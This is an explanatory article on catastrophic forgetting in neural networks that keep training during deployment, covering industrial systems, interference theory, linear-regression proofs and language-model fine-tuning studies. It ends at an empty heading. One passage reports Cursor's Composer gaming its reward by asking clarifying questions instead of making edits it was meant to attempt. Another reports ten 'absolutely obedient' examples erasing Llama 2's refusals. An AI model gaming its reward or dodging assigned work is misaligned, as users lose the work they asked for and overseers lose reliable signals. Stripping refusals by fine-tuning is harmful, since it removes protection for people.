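# Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks That Keep Training During Deployment: Decaying Learning Rates and Formal Proofs of Slow Adaptation

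## Networks that go on learning while they are in use

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp rise in a neural network's error on inputs it used to handle well, caused by further training on other inputs. Researchers have known of it since 1989. It matters most for networks that keep training after release, because the examples they receive on a given day rarely cover everything they must still do. A simple defence is to adjust the network's weights in small steps, or in steps that shrink over time. Judging how well this works, and how much can be proved about it, requires some background on how networks train.

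A neural network is a function that turns an input (an image, a sentence, a user's listening history) into an output such as a label, a next word or a ranking. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the next. A toy model has a few thousand of them and a large one many billions. For each training example a loss L measures how far the output falls from the desired one. The training program computes the gradient ∇L, a list of slopes giving the rate at which L would change as each weight rises, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

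w ← w − η∇L

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Real systems average the gradient over a batch of examples, and many rescale it separately for each weight, but the rule keeps this general form.

A network with a single weight w shows the effect of the learning rate η. Suppose the output is w, the desired output is y, and the loss is ½(w − y)². The gradient is then w − y, and the update is w ← (1 − η)w + ηy. With η = 0.1, the new weight is nine-tenths of the old weight plus one-tenth of y, and with η = 1, it is just y. Larger networks are harder to analyze because each weight affects the output for many inputs, but the learning rate still governs how much a new example can overwrite what the network learned from earlier ones.

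### Frozen weights and moving weights

Most people who use a chatbot are using a network that has stopped training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle of a large language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights don't change after the freeze, so evaluators test the same model that users later receive. Developers collect feedback and train new versions, but they test each version and release it as a separate product. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) observe that practitioners in other parts of industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all their data at intervals, despite the expense, because training on the new data alone does not work.

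In the continuing life cycle, training does not stop at deployment. The network answers requests, its operator records what users do next, and those records become new training examples. Because the weights in use next month will differ from those tested this month, some writers hold that evaluations of such systems go out of date. The operator usually runs two copies, one that trains and one that serves users, and transfers weights from the first to the second on a schedule. Users see changes only when weights are transferred, though the training copy may take thousands of steps between transfers.

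Both life cycles differ from the ways a frozen model can appear to remember. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot recalls a user's name by reading a separate database of stored chat information, much as it would read an attached file. In retrieval, software similarly fetches documents and places them in the model's context, the text the model can use while composing an answer. The weights do not change in either case. This matters when something goes wrong, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

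Low-rank adaptation is a partial exception. It trains a small set of weights added to a frozen base model. The operator can always go back to the base model, but training the added weights can change the combined network's responses to old inputs.

### Where weights change from live use

Recommendation and advertising are the fields where continued training is routine. *Inherit4Rec* (September 2026), a paper on enlarging recommendation models, treats it as standard practice in the industry. In each time window, the model receives a batch of logged interactions that pair user and item features with feedback such as clicks, views or purchases, and an update turns the current checkpoint into the next one. Each checkpoint contains the weights and the training state, including the learning-rate schedule and statistics about past training, so the size of each step can depend on how long the model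 has been running.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, is one of the fuller accounts of a system that keeps learning while in use. The system divides its weights into two groups. Sparse weights sit in large tables, with a row of numbers for each user, video or other item. Dense weights make up the network layers that every prediction passes through. The operator sends changed table rows to the serving machines about once a minute, and the dense weights once a day, when traffic is low. Liu and colleagues found no conspicuous loss from serving fresh rows alongside day-old dense weights, because the dense weights change much more slowly. The division matters for forgetting because a video's row changes only when that video appears in the data, whereas a change to the dense weights alters the response to everyone.

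ByteDance's evidence for frequent updates comes partly from a public advertising dataset covering seven days. They trained a model on the first five days, split the last two into consecutive pieces, and had the model predict each piece before training on it. They scored it on a 0–100 version of AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks clicked items above unclicked ones. A model updated every five hours scored 79.66 and one updated every half hour scored 79.80, compared with about 79.4 for a model that was not updated. On a live advertising model, the gain over batch training was far larger, between 14 and 18 per cent on each of seven days. Both tests score the model on the traffic that comes next, so they would not reveal a loss of accuracy on cases that had dropped out of the traffic. ByteDance also deliberately discards some of the past by letting a table row expire after its user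 or item has been inactive for a set period.

Update intervals have since shortened. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that an update took roughly three to six hours to reach users in 2021–2022, ten to thirty minutes after a redesign in 2022–2023, and about one minute in the system that followed. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a component of Instagram Reels, in production since late 2025, that streams newly computed item descriptions to the serving machines every 15 seconds. It stores each description using the ordinary update rule with a learning rate of 1, so the new value completely replaces the old one. This does little harm because each row describes one item and the network can compute it again, but the same learning rate would do more harm if applied to shared dense weights.

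Other operators work at a similar pace. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender at Yandex Music whose weights reach production every ten minutes. The median delay between a listening event and an updated model is 45 minutes, partly because the system waits for the listening session to accumulate. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, continually trains the advertising model in *TAGR* (2026) on small batches and periodically copies it to the machines that serve its live-stream advertising system, which has more than 400 million daily users.

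Operators differ in what they check before new weights go live. Meta (2024) described a program that tests every newly published model snapshot on held-out data to determine whether it may serve traffic. The program covered more than 90 per cent of the company's advertising ranking models. For the faster updates of 2025, Meta gave the owners of each model a choice of checks. The most careful option is tens of minutes of validation, followed by a staged release in which a tenth of the serving machines run the new version for 15 minutes before the rest load it. The lightest consists of sanity checks and a quick way to roll back, assuming that failures are rare and that the benefit of fresher weights outweighs the harm. Full snapshots go through the most careful checks, while some owners use the lightest for incremental updates. The accounts of the update loops at ByteDance and Yandex mention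 no test between training and serving.

Even a test before every release may miss forgetting. Testing on held-out data from recent traffic will catch a corrupted snapshot, but those data contain few examples of cases that have become rare. Meta does not say how far back its held-out data go.

Outside recommendation, the clearest examples come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The reward depends on whether the user accepts the suggestion. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion, so the expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance exceeds a quarter.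 The method needs data from the current version of the model, so each training step requires a new release. Releasing a checkpoint and gathering the next round of data took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The post mentions no test before each release. In October 2025, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, part of the documentation for the reinforcement-learning library RLinf, described the model as recently introduced.

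Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a larger model that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments models process) from user interactions, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs a suite of coding tests to check for significant regressions before deployment. In a live comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

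The same team also describes a regression caused by training. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but the engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. The training signal itself favoured the change, so this was not forgetting in the strict sense, but an operator watching only the reward would have trouble telling the two apart.

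At the start of 2026, general-purpose chat models did not yet keep learning while in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that January that frontier models did not yet have continual learning at scale, and Transformer likewise described their weights as frozen on deployment. Cursor's models fall somewhere in between, since users get fixed weights for a few hours and then slightly different ones.

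### Streams, drift and the measurement of forgetting

The input stream of a deployed network is the sequence of examples it receives and trains on, in order of arrival. van de Ven and colleagues give a convenient way to describe one. Suppose the network faces several kinds of case, and let D₁, D₂ and so on stand for the distribution of examples within each kind. The example that arrives at time n then comes from the mixture

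π₁(n)D₁ + π₂(n)D₂ + …

where the proportions π add up to one and may change over time. A stream is representative if its recent stretch has the same mix of cases as everything the network must still handle. A music recommender that trains through December on a flood of Christmas songs has an unrepresentative stream, because in January it must again serve listeners who want something else.

Drift is gradual change in the inputs or in the correct responses to them. For example, listeners may tire of a singer, so that a recommendation that was right in March is wrong in June. The network should then discard the old response. The December recommender's January responses, however, were still right and had only stopped appearing in the data. The update rule receives only the data stream, so it cannot distinguish the two situations. Liu and colleagues built their system for the first, because they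 believed that a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next, whereas the patterns of images and language barely change over centuries.

Forgetting is the rise in error on earlier cases caused by training on later ones. The standard measure assumes that a network trains on tasks 1 to T in sequence. Write E(i, j) for the error on task i just after the network has finished training on task j. The forgetting of task i is then

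Fᵢ = E(i, T) − E(i, i)

that is, the error on task i after all training minus the error just after task i. If a network misclassifies 5 per cent of the images in its first task when it finishes that task, and 40 per cent at the end, it has forgotten 35 percentage points. Researchers commonly average Fᵢ over all tasks but the last. A negative value means that later training improved the earlier task.

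There are other measures of forgetting besides this one, and the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained small networks to tell apart two classes of handwritten digit, then two others, and then repeated both tasks. They compared four versions of the update rule. RMSProp did far better than the others on retention, the accuracy left on the first task after training on the second. Plain gradient descent was clearly best on relearning, which is how much faster the network mastered the first task the second time. A network can therefore lose accuracy on an old task while keeping much of what it needs to relearn it.

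A live stream has no marked tasks, so an operator must adapt the measure of forgetting. One way is to keep a fixed set of earlier cases and compare the network's error on them before and after a stretch of training. Ashley and colleagues also examine pairwise interference, which is the change in the loss on example a after one update on example b. A positive value means the update on b increased the loss on a. This measure suits continuous streams because it needs no boundary between tasks, though a small effect at each step does not by itself establish how large the total is after a million steps.

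A learning rate of zero guarantees low forgetting, but it leaves a network without plasticity, the ability to learn new things from further training. Van de Ven and colleagues describe the trade-off between keeping old knowledge and acquiring new knowledge as a long-standing dilemma of the field. Long training on a sequence of tasks can also reduce plasticity, even if the learning rate is never lowered.

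Measurements of forgetting cover only the test cases someone thought to keep. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave, aim for wider guarantees. For instance, a theorem about a learning rule can bound how far the weights stray from the best ones on any data stream that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, can check every step of the proof. Verifying a particular network means proving that, with one trained set of weights, it meets a specification for every input in a stated range. The specification is a precise statement of the behaviour the network must preserve.

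## Why training on new inputs overwrites old responses

A training step that lowers the loss on a new input also changes the loss on inputs the network already handles. Write L_old and L_new for the two losses. The step moves the weights by −η∇L_new, and a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the effect on the old loss:

L_old(w − η∇L_new) ≤ L_old(w) − η ∇L_old·∇L_new + ½βη²‖∇L_new‖²

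A gradient step of size η on the new loss changes the old loss by about −η∇L_old·∇L_new, with an error of at most ½βη²‖∇L_new‖². This change is the pairwise interference that Ashley and colleagues examined. The product ∇L_old·∇L_new is found by multiplying the slopes of the two losses at each weight and adding up the results. In the error bound, ‖∇L_new‖ is the length of the new gradient, and β bounds the curvature of the old loss, meaning how fast its gradient can change as the weights move.

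A weight contributes to the product only if both losses depend on it. If training on each input would change the shared weights in similar ways, the product is positive and the old loss falls along with the new one. For example, training on one person's handwriting usually helps with another's. If the changes would be in opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises. The product is zero when the inputs use separate weights, as two videos do in the tables of ByteDance's recommender. It can also be zero because agreement at some weights cancels disagreement at others, but then the second-order term may still raise the old loss.

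Halving the learning rate halves the first-order harm from each step and quarters the bound on the second-order harm. But the network then needs about twice as many steps to learn the new input, so the total first-order harm stays roughly the same. A low learning rate alone therefore delays this part of forgetting but does not prevent it.

### Two inputs that do not conflict

A model with three weights is enough to show how training on a new input overwrites an old response. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error (output minus target) times the input. The weights start at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Input A = (1, 1, 0) has target 1, and the model outputs exactly 1. Input B = (0, 1, 1) has target −1, but the model outputs 0.5, an error of 1.5.

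The gradient for B is 1.5 × (0, 1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on B gives weights (0.5, 0.35, −0.15). B's output improves from 0.5 to 0.2, but A's output falls from 1 to 0.85 because A also uses the middle weight. A's gradient was zero before the step, so the rise in A's loss to about 0.011 is entirely second-order, and it is within the bound of 0.045. At the next step, A has an error of −0.15 and B has an error of 1.2. The product of their gradients is −0.15 × 1.2 × 1 = −0.18, where the final 1 is the overlap between the two inputs. The first-order term now adds 0.018 to A's loss, and the second-order term adds another 0.007.

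Each step on B moves the weights along the same line, and training stops when B's output reaches −1. At that point the weights are (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) and A's output has fallen to 0.25. Any learning rate between 0 and 1 leads to this endpoint, but smaller rates take longer. The table shows what happens if the model then returns to A and keeps alternating between the two, training each time until it meets the target.

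| Stage | Weights | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After B | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 |
| After A again | (0.875, 0.125, −0.75) | 1 | −0.625 |
| After B again | (0.875, −0.0625, −0.9375) | 0.8125 | −1 |
| Limit | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

A's shortfall after each turn on B is 0.75, 0.1875, and about 0.047, each a quarter of the value before it. The limit (1, 0, −1) satisfies both targets, so the tasks never conflicted. The forgetting came from training on B for a long time without A.

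### Addition facts

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it knew them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. Although the two sets of sums are compatible, the network's accuracy on sums with a 1 fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within one to five passes through the sums with a 2. After five more passes it was 1 per cent, and by fifteen passes the network got none of them right.

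In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn adjectives paired with nonsense syllables, then new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first adjectives gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen repeated this design with a network, they again saw recall of the first set collapse. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in networks with shared weights, but they had tended to describe the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

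Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks as models of human recognition memory by presenting items one after another and checking what the networks retained. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as new ones arrived. Unlike people, they also failed to become steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned.

Many of the early remedies tried to reduce the overlap between the internal patterns that different inputs produce, which brings the gradient product closer to zero. French's method, which sharpened the activity of a few units and damped the rest, reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. It also made the network generalise less well to new examples, because the shared weights that cause interference also allow learning from one example to transfer to another. McRae and Hetherington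 got better results by first training the network on random samples from a highly structured domain. New examples then resembled what the network had already learned, and catastrophic interference disappeared.

### When forgetting vanishes in linear regression

Linear regression is the setting where theorists can say exactly when sequential training forgets. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a linear model that trains on one task until it fits perfectly, then on the next, with no access to earlier data. Each task has a matrix of inputs X and a list of targets y, and the update is

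wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + X⁺(y − Xwₜ₋₁)

where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. Geometrically, the weights drop straight onto the nearest point that solves the current task. This is the step in the table above. The theory assumes that each task has infinitely many solutions and that at least one set of weights solves every task.

Under these assumptions, no training step moves the weights further from the joint solution, but the model can still forget. In the example, training on B cuts the distance to (1, 0, −1) from about 1.22 to 0.61, while the error on A grows from 0 to 0.75. Proving that the distance to the ideal weights never grows is therefore not enough to guarantee that the model keeps its old behaviour.

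How much the model forgets depends on the angles between tasks. A and B lie 60 degrees apart, so A's error is multiplied by cos² 60° = ¼ each round. Evron and colleagues prove that training on a second task leaves the first intact, whatever the targets, only if every angle between them is 0 or 90 degrees. In their formula, the angle that causes the most forgetting after one pass through two tasks is 45 degrees. If the tasks keep recurring, that angle shrinks towards zero, because training on a nearly identical task corrects very little each time.

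The order of tasks matters even more. If each task appears once, in an order chosen to cause forgetting, worst-case forgetting approaches the maximum possible as the number of tasks grows. In the example that proves this, each task resembles the one before it, so the weights barely move toward a solution that fits all the tasks, while the last task is nearly orthogonal to most of the earlier ones. Gradual change in the inputs therefore does not protect against forgetting. If T tasks recur in a fixed cycle, forgetting after k task visits is at most T²/√k, so it approaches zero as k grows, but with ten tasks this bound guarantees a value below 0.1 only after a million visits. If the tasks come in random order, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent constraints per task.

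That left open whether the random order itself helps or only the repetition of tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) settled this with Theorem 4.3, which shows that forgetting shrinks under random order even if no task ever repeats. But a bound that does not depend on the number of weights falls only as 1/k^¼. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) improves this to 1/k, the best rate any method can achieve, by increasingly penalising movement of the weights, which acts much like lowering the learning rate. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) constructs a sequence of d − 1 compatible tasks after which the average loss is still at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), which does not shrink to zero as d grows.

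These theorems extend to neural networks only if the networks are very wide and their weights change so little during training that the networks behave almost like linear models. The theorems also require a single set of weights that fits both the old and the new targets, which cannot exist if the correct response to A changes.

### How much language models lose

Large language models begin with the advantage McRae and Hetherington identified, broad training on highly structured data. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, can still make them forget a great deal. In a simple demonstration from *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only two million weights to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed completely as it learned the later ones.

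In larger models, the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers supplied by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. After supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy on other tasks fell by 27.8, 38.5 and 36.4 percentage points respectively. The largest fall after reinforcement learning was 7.7 points, or 3.4 points with GRPO, the more effective of the two algorithms they tried. Qwen 2.5 7B lost between 5.6 and 29.2 points under supervised fine-tuning and almost nothing under GRPO.

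Averages like these can hide losses when gains offset them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) instead counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Most of the training stages it examined caused low to moderate forgetting, so the collapses in the other experiments are probably not typical.

Part of the loss may be unavoidable because the network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues estimate that a modern language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. They trained two models with six million weights each on mostly English text, one on about 20 tokens per weight and the other on about 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier outputs. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily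 trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. It no longer had a joint solution, a setting of the weights that works for both languages, which the linear theory assumes exists.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less, and when it does not

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offered an influential explanation of the gap. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with three billion weights on maths, science questions or tool use, dozens of times with different settings, and compared accuracy on the new task with accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved on the new task, its accuracy on the unrelated benchmarks barely changed under reinforcement learning but declined under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

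The explanation rests on how far the model's outputs move on the new task. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of output y before and after fine-tuning. In a toy experiment with images, a curve fitted to this number accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In language models it accounted for 71 per cent. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse in the toy experiment, at 34 to 58 per cent. Some networks moved a long way without forgetting, and others forgot after small movements. That is awkward for anyone relying on a low learning rate, which directly limits only the movement of the weights.

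Reinforcement learning keeps the KL divergence from the original model small because it is on-policy, meaning it trains on outputs the current model already produces with reasonable probability. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the original in KL divergence. They also built supervised labels for the toy task that minimised this divergence. Training on those labels preserved more than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the data matter more than the algorithm.

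Other work links forgetting to individual tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that supervised data contain many tokens to which a model assigns low probability while confidently predicting a different one, and that on-policy data contain few. Ignoring these tokens during training nearly eliminated forgetting. This agrees with the interference formula, since a confident wrong prediction usually produces a large gradient and therefore a large change to shared weights.

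*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion using probability distributions with separate old and new peaks. The supervised objective gives the old peak no weight at its optimum unless the data includes old examples. Reinforcement learning disturbs the old peak only slightly if the two peaks are far apart. However, this result assumes a training target that explicitly retains the old behaviour, so part of the protection comes from that assumption.

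KL divergence has not consistently predicted forgetting across studies. Chen and colleagues, who also credit on-policy data, found that the link did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, based on only six runs per combination of model and task. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods shifted a model's outputs by almost the same amount on a different measure of distance, yet one kept 83 per cent of its earlier performance and the other 95 per cent. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal circuits but learns the new task more slowly, so some of its advantage may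 come from changing the model less.

A more serious objection is that the comparisons used the wrong learning rates. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, and varied the learning rate independently of whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and which model wrote the text made little difference. With one of the two loss functions they tried, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one.

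Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate in one version of supervised fine-tuning, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the case in which Chen's team had seen the most forgetting and varied both the learning rate and the batch size. Smaller batches allow more training steps in the same two passes through the data. One combination of learning rate and batch size beat the earlier supervised result on the new task, matched reinforcement learning and left old abilities essentially unharmed. In a separate tool-use experiment, gentler settings lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points of earlier performance.

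For models of up to about eight billion weights, much of the gap between the two methods seems to come from settings chosen to maximise the score on the new task. Results from Marek and colleagues help to reconcile this with the fact that first-order harm does not depend on step size. They fine-tuned English models until all reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns, and below a certain point halving the rate only doubled the number of steps.

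Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, so the set of problems it can learn from changes as it trains, even if the dataset stays fixed. They saved the successful answers from several reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model learning to code, the average drop from the best success rate on each problem was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. Both runs used the same examples, so the order caused the extra forgetting, as it did with A and B.

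### Erased or hidden

A network that gives wrong answers about old material may still retain knowledge of it. Soon after the first reports of catastrophic forgetting, Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have lost everything and found that they often relearned the old material very quickly. French notes that later work found cases where networks did not relearn quickly.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. They taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. At the start, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, so their product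 in the interference formula was negative. To see what remained, the team briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for the copy taken after 150 steps and to 96 per cent for the copy taken at the end of training. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must still have stored those facts.

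In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observed a model's recall of old facts collapse, partly recover while it trained only on new facts, and then slowly decline. In their account, the internal patterns for different facts share a component, just as A and B share the middle weight. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, early training pushes every old pattern in the same direction. The old facts stay distinct from one another, but the model now favours answers from the wrong part of the vocabulary. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift interferes, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

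The team then tested this explanation on OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model. Recall of old facts recovered on its own when the new facts were arbitrary, such as employers assigned at random to invented people. It never recovered when the new facts followed a pattern, because the shared shift remained useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost recall. In a smaller model that the team trained, a higher learning rate made recall fall further, so some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates may be recoverable in the same way.

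A hidden fact is as useless to a network's users as an erased one until somebody restores access to it, but this can take little training. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that redefined it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests dropped from 100 per cent to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99 per cent.

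## Input streams that leave out what the network must still know

Live streams can leave gaps like the one that made the three-weight model lose its response to input A. The simplest of several causes is a long run of similar inputs. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes controllers that learned four parking tasks one after another, starting with perpendicular bays and switching to 25-degree diagonal bays after 500,000 steps. With two of the three learning algorithms, success in perpendicular bays dropped sharply after the switch. With the third, SAC, it lasted until about step 1.25 million, probably because SAC trains on examples drawn from a store of a million past steps. If the store discards its oldest contents first, half of the perpendicular examples were gone by that step.

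Rare cases never leave the stream entirely, so a network's declining performance on them is easier to miss. In network security, almost all traffic is harmless, and the detector's job is to find the rest. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports heavy forgetting in detectors that trained on intrusion datasets in sequence, with a forgetting measure of up to 46.7 for one type of detector and 39.9 for another. As with language models, an average can hide such losses. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's path, an update changed the outcome on 26 to 29 per cent of the driving scenarios outside the group it trained on. The overall success rate on those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because new successes offset most of the new failures. The new failures could still include serious ones, such as hitting a child who runs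 into the road.

Seasonal conditions disappear for months and then come back. A music recommender that releases new weights every ten minutes, as Yandex's does, makes about 48,000 releases between one December and the next, and hardly any of that training involves Christmas songs. If the service also deleted table rows after six months without activity, under an expiry rule like ByteDance's, the rows for those songs would be gone before listeners wanted them again. Evron and colleagues' worst-case bound for recurring tasks shrinks too slowly to give much assurance that repetition will fix this. Van de Ven and colleagues add that, for many continual-learning methods, it is unclear how they could benefit when an old task returns.

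Gaps in feedback are harder to deal with because the network helps create them. Suppose that users of Cursor's Tab would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent at which a suggestion is worth showing, but an unlucky batch of data trains the model to behave as if the figure were 20 per cent. Tab then stops making that kind of suggestion, and no later data corrects the mistake because users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see.

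Generative models can also end up training on text or images that earlier models produced, and the resulting decline is called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting by cause, since collapse comes from recycling a model's own output and forgetting comes from interference between tasks. The review associates forgetting mainly with classifiers, but the language-model experiments leave little doubt that generative networks forget too. A deployed system may well have both problems at once.

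### Dependence that averages out

Successive examples in a live stream usually resemble one another, but this alone need not stop a network from learning. Suppose a network has one weight w, updated by w ← (1 − η)w + ηy, and two kinds of case share that weight, one with target y = 1 and the other with y = −1. The best compromise is w = 0. If the cases arrive in alternating runs of ten and the learning rate η is 0.01, w ends up swinging between about −0.05 and 0.05. With runs of a thousand, it swings almost all the way between −1 and 1, and by the end of each run the network has forgotten the other case. Lowering η to 0.0001 reduces the swing to between about −0.05 and 0.05 again.

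In effect, the network averages over roughly its last 1/η examples, so runs of one case average out only if they are much shorter than that. If one of the two cases never returns, w ends up at the other's target, and a lower learning rate only delays this.

Shen, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *SGD with Dependent Data*, work out how much dependence gradient descent can tolerate in linear regression. Each target equals x·β* plus noise, where x is the input and β* is a fixed list of ideal weights. Inputs and noise may both depend on everything that came before. The main conditions on the input Xₜ at time t are

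E[Xₜ | past] = 0 and E[XₜXₜᵀ | past] ⪰ λ_min I, with λ_min > 0

The first condition makes the next input average zero, whatever the past. The second requires it to keep varying in every direction, by at least λ_min, even after one takes the whole history into account. Then, with a constant learning rate no greater than λ_min/(dλ_max²), the weights βₜ satisfy, with high probability,

‖βₜ − β*‖² ≤ 5(1 − ηλ_min/2)ᵗ ‖β₀ − β*‖² + 5(λ_max/λ_min)ησ²d

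Here d is the number of weights, λ_max bounds the spread of the inputs, and σ measures the noise. The first term is the starting error, which decays exponentially. The second is a residual error caused by the noise and proportional to η. With a suitable decaying learning rate, the squared error falls roughly as d/t, much as it would if the examples were independent.

The zero-average condition rules out ordinary runs of similar inputs, because after a hundred Christmas songs the next input will probably differ from the long-run average in the same direction. The condition does allow some dependence between inputs. In one example that meets it, each input contains a piece of the previous input, scaled by a multiplier that averages zero. The calculation with one weight shows that runs of similar inputs can still average out, and a computer-checked convergence proof exists for dependent samples.

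Missing inputs affect the guarantee through λ_min. In a model with two weights and two kinds of case, where each kind uses its own weight and arrives with a random sign, λ_min is the share of the rarer case. The starting error is guaranteed to fade at a rate of ηλ_min/2, and the largest learning rate the theorem allows is also proportional to λ_min. The guarantee therefore allows a case that is ten times rarer to take a hundred times as many examples to learn. If the case stops appearing, λ_min is zero and there is no guarantee. Control engineers call this a lack of excitation.

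In this example, the missing case's weight would at least stay unchanged, because the two cases, unlike A and B, do not overlap.

The same theory covers feedback, where a learner observes the reward only for the action it chooses. The remedy is exploration, which means occasionally acting at random. Shen, Zhang and Zhou prove that gradient descent can reach the best possible rates both for estimating the weights and for regret, the reward lost compared with the best choices. Their proof covers exploration schedules in which the number of random choices grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, or about a thousand in a million, ignoring constants. A product like Tab would explore by occasionally showing a suggestion that the model expects users to reject.

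### Obsolete or merely unseen

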